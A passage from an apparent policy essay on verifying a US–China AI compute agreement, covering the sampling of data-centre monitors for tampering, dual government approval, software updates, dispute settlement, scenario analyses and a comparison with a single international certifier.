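The verifying state worries more about what happens after installation, so each year it picks some working monitors to withdraw. Because these have handled secret data, the two sides destroy the monitors' memory on site, and the verifying state takes the remaining parts home. If the host had tampered with 4 of a data centre's 40 monitors, the verifying state would have a 43% chance of picking at least one of them by withdrawing 5. Over three years, the chance would rise to 81%. The laboratory would still have to recognise the tampering, which it could not do if the only traces had been in the memory.

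#### Separate approval by each side

A model enters service only when both governments have approved it. Each government tests for the assurance it needs and does not rely on the other's certificate. A government that does not answer within 90 days loses its right to object, so one that wants to obstruct the agreement must at least give a written reason.

Until a data centre has approved monitors, the host must admit resident inspectors or switch off its larger clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. The rule would give a host that dislikes foreign inspectors in the building a reason to approve a monitor.

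#### Treatment of software updates

Routine updates need both approvals within 30 days, a shorter deadline than for a new model because examiners only have to study the changes. The build must be reproducible.

For an urgent patch, each side has 72 hours to read the changes and check the build. The patch then runs provisionally for 30 days, while the host may hold each outgoing message for a day and compare it with digests from its own equipment. If either side refuses final approval, inspectors stand in for the monitors until the supplier produces an acceptable version.

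#### Protection of vendors' secrets from competitors

Nobody who works for Nvidia, Huawei or another chip vendor may examine a competitor's documents, and examiners may not join a competitor for three years afterwards. They read the documents in a supervised room. Each copy contains small, harmless differences, so a leaked copy could be traced to its source. If an examiner leaks a design, the state that nominated them compensates the vendor.

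These rules would deter an engineer looking for a better job, but probably not an intelligence service that could use a stolen design without revealing it. The narrow scope of the examination protects vendors more than the rules do, because the monitors need few of the vendors' documents.

#### Suspension

Either side may immediately suspend a monitor model for up to 30 days if it reports a specific fault in the model. Inspectors replace the suspended monitors. If a government blocks the other side's access for more than 30 days, the other side may suspend its own obligations at a similar number of data centres.

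The time limits matter because AI chips can do a great deal of work in a month. A data centre with 20,000 H200 chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform

20,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

in 30 days. That is about twice the amount of training computation above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk. In three days, the same data centre could perform a tenth as much.

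#### Settlement of disputes

A joint commission has five days to resolve a dispute. If it fails, the case goes to a panel with one expert from each side and a third from another country, drawn by lot from a list both sides approved in advance. The panel tries to reproduce the reported fault on a monitor from the two-key store. It does not rule on who caused the fault or why.

### Three events under the agreement

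#### One side reports a backdoor

Suppose China reports that the American monitors leak data through the timing of their messages, and the United States denies it. Under the suspension term, China can disconnect the monitors at once but must admit inspectors in their place. The term on disputes then determines whether the monitors return.

If the panel reproduces the leak, the model stays out of service until the United States repairs it, even if the United States insists that the leak was an accident. Until then, the United States loses its regular stream of digests, and inspectors who count chips and read records are a poor substitute. China cannot recover whatever has already leaked.

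The panel may also find nothing wrong with the stored monitors. A single altered device in Beijing could still be leaking, but China has had custody of that device, so the United States can reply that China altered it. The parties would probably have to replace the device and continue without settling the dispute.

China might refuse to describe the leak because that would expose an intelligence source. Its suspension would then expire after 30 days, and it would have to reconnect the monitors or break the agreement. A true accusation could therefore fail for lack of evidence, but without this rule either side could stop monitoring whenever it wanted by claiming to have secret evidence.

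#### An urgent patch arrives before re-evaluation

In another case, an American laboratory discovers that a technician with physical access can make the monitors sign false digests. The United States has a patch, and the term on software updates gives Chinese examiners 72 hours to study it. But anyone who compares the new code with the old can find the flaw, so Chinese technicians would have three days to exploit it.

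The United States can reduce this risk by sending inspectors to the data centres before it hands over the patch. China may still have found the flaw earlier, so the United States loses confidence in every report since installation. China has to run code that its examiners have studied for only three days. It should catch a crude leak by checking outgoing messages against its own digests, but it might miss one hidden in the timing of the messages.

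If the flaw harmed the host instead, China could suspend the monitors and wait, which would give the United States the stronger reason to hurry. Either government could also abuse the procedure by calling an ordinary update urgent, and a malicious update could do damage within the 30 provisional days. The parties might therefore limit urgent patches to changes that repair a demonstrated flaw.

#### A government bars the other side's staff

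The nomination term would let the United States reject an individual Chinese examiner on listed grounds, and China could then send somebody else. If the United States instead refused visas to all Chinese examiners after a spy scandal, it would break that term, and the suspension term would determine the consequences.

China's monitoring equipment in American data centres keeps running for a while, but China can no longer repair it or withdraw samples. After 30 days, China may suspend its own obligations at a similar number of data centres. The panel can do little because the two sides agree on the facts. Both sides lose much of their monitoring, although technicians from a third country could keep the equipment running if both governments accepted them.

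The states would otherwise have to rely more on their own intelligence services. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among the verification methods that a state may be able to use without the other's cooperation, but they warn that its effectiveness is unclear and that third parties would find it harder to check the results.

### Two approvals or a single international certifier

The two governments could instead let one international organisation examine the monitors, and both accept its decision. The assumptions used here to compare the two arrangements are again invented.

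With the same figures as in the earlier calculation for laboratories, a pass from the host's own laboratory lowers the chance of a backdoor that harms the host from 10% to 4.3%. An international certifier can recruit better examiners, who find 80% of backdoors instead of 60%, but there is a chance q that the supplier's government secretly controls it, in which case it passes everything. It therefore misses a backdoor with probability

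m = q + 0.2(1 − q)

If q is 20%, m is 0.36, and a pass leaves a 3.8% chance of a backdoor. The certifier is more useful to the host than the host's own laboratory if q is below 25%. A government that remembers Crypto AG might well put q above 25%, and would then do better to rely on its own laboratory.

| | Two separate approvals | Single certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a backdoor after a pass | 4.3% | 3.8% if q is 20%; 6.3% if q is 50% |
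| Average time to examine a model | 70 days | 60 days |
| Access to the design | Both governments' examiners | The certifier's staff |
| Chance that somebody blocks a sound monitor | 19% | 10% |

A single certifier would be only slightly faster than two. If an examination takes between 30 and 90 days, with every length equally likely, one examination takes 60 days on average. Two simultaneous examinations take 70 days on average, because both must finish. A refusal would cause a much longer delay than the 10 days added by the second examination.

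The certifier's clearest advantage is in reducing obstruction. If two governments each independently block 10% of sound monitors for political reasons, together they block 19% (1 − 0.9²). The table uses an assumed rate of 10% for a certifier. But governments could also obstruct a certifier, for example by withholding its budget or refusing visas to its staff.

The value of secrecy depends on what the certifier examines. In this agreement both sides may see the monitor's design anyway, so keeping rival examiners out would protect very little. Secrecy would matter more if the certifier examined the AI chips themselves, because Nvidia would much rather show its designs to an international organisation than to CNITSEC. That organisation would then hold the secrets of several competing vendors and become an attractive target for spies.

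The two governments also disagree about international institutions. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump rejects worldwide regulation of AI, as Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reported in November. The United States would therefore probably oppose a certifier under the United Nations, though the two countries could create a smaller body of their own.

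For simple monitors, two separate approvals seem better because neither government has to trust an outside organisation, and the open design leaves few secrets to protect. Combining separate approvals with the certifier would give the host more assurance. If the certifier and the host's laboratory missed different faults, a pass from both would leave a 1.6% chance of a backdoor at q = 20%. But each government would regain its veto, which would remove the certifier's main advantage.

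### If the host has no vote

Under an export control, the United States can require a monitor without asking the state where the chips will run. In that case, most of the terms for evaluators change or disappear.

| Term | What remains under an export control |
|---|---|
| Nomination and veto | The United States chooses or approves the laboratories, as under the H200 rule |
| Shared requirements | American requirements, which the host can read if Washington publishes them |
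| Access to designs | Whatever the vendor decides to show the host |
| Choice of samples | The host can take apart chips it has bought |
| Separate approval | The host can only decide whether to buy |
| Software updates | The vendor issues them, and a host that refuses may lose support |
| Protection of vendors' secrets | Largely intact, since rival examiners see few documents |
| Suspension | The United States can stop exports, and the host can stop using the chips |
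| Settlement of disputes | No joint panel; the host can complain to the vendor or retaliate |

Protection of vendors' secrets survives best. Sampling survives in part, because a host can buy chips through several sellers and take some apart, but it would not have the design files to compare them with.

The host no longer has a vote over the equipment and can only decide whether to buy it. Chinese buyers have mostly decided against the H200, and TechRadar quotes Bessent as reporting "a paucity of orders" for it.

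The United States could restore some of the terms voluntarily. It could publish the monitor's source code, let hosts read the requirements and give them time to examine updates. Such an offer would make most sense for third countries such as Malaysia, which the rule does not target. The United States could give Malaysia's examiners a vote on monitors in Malaysian data centres without giving one to China.
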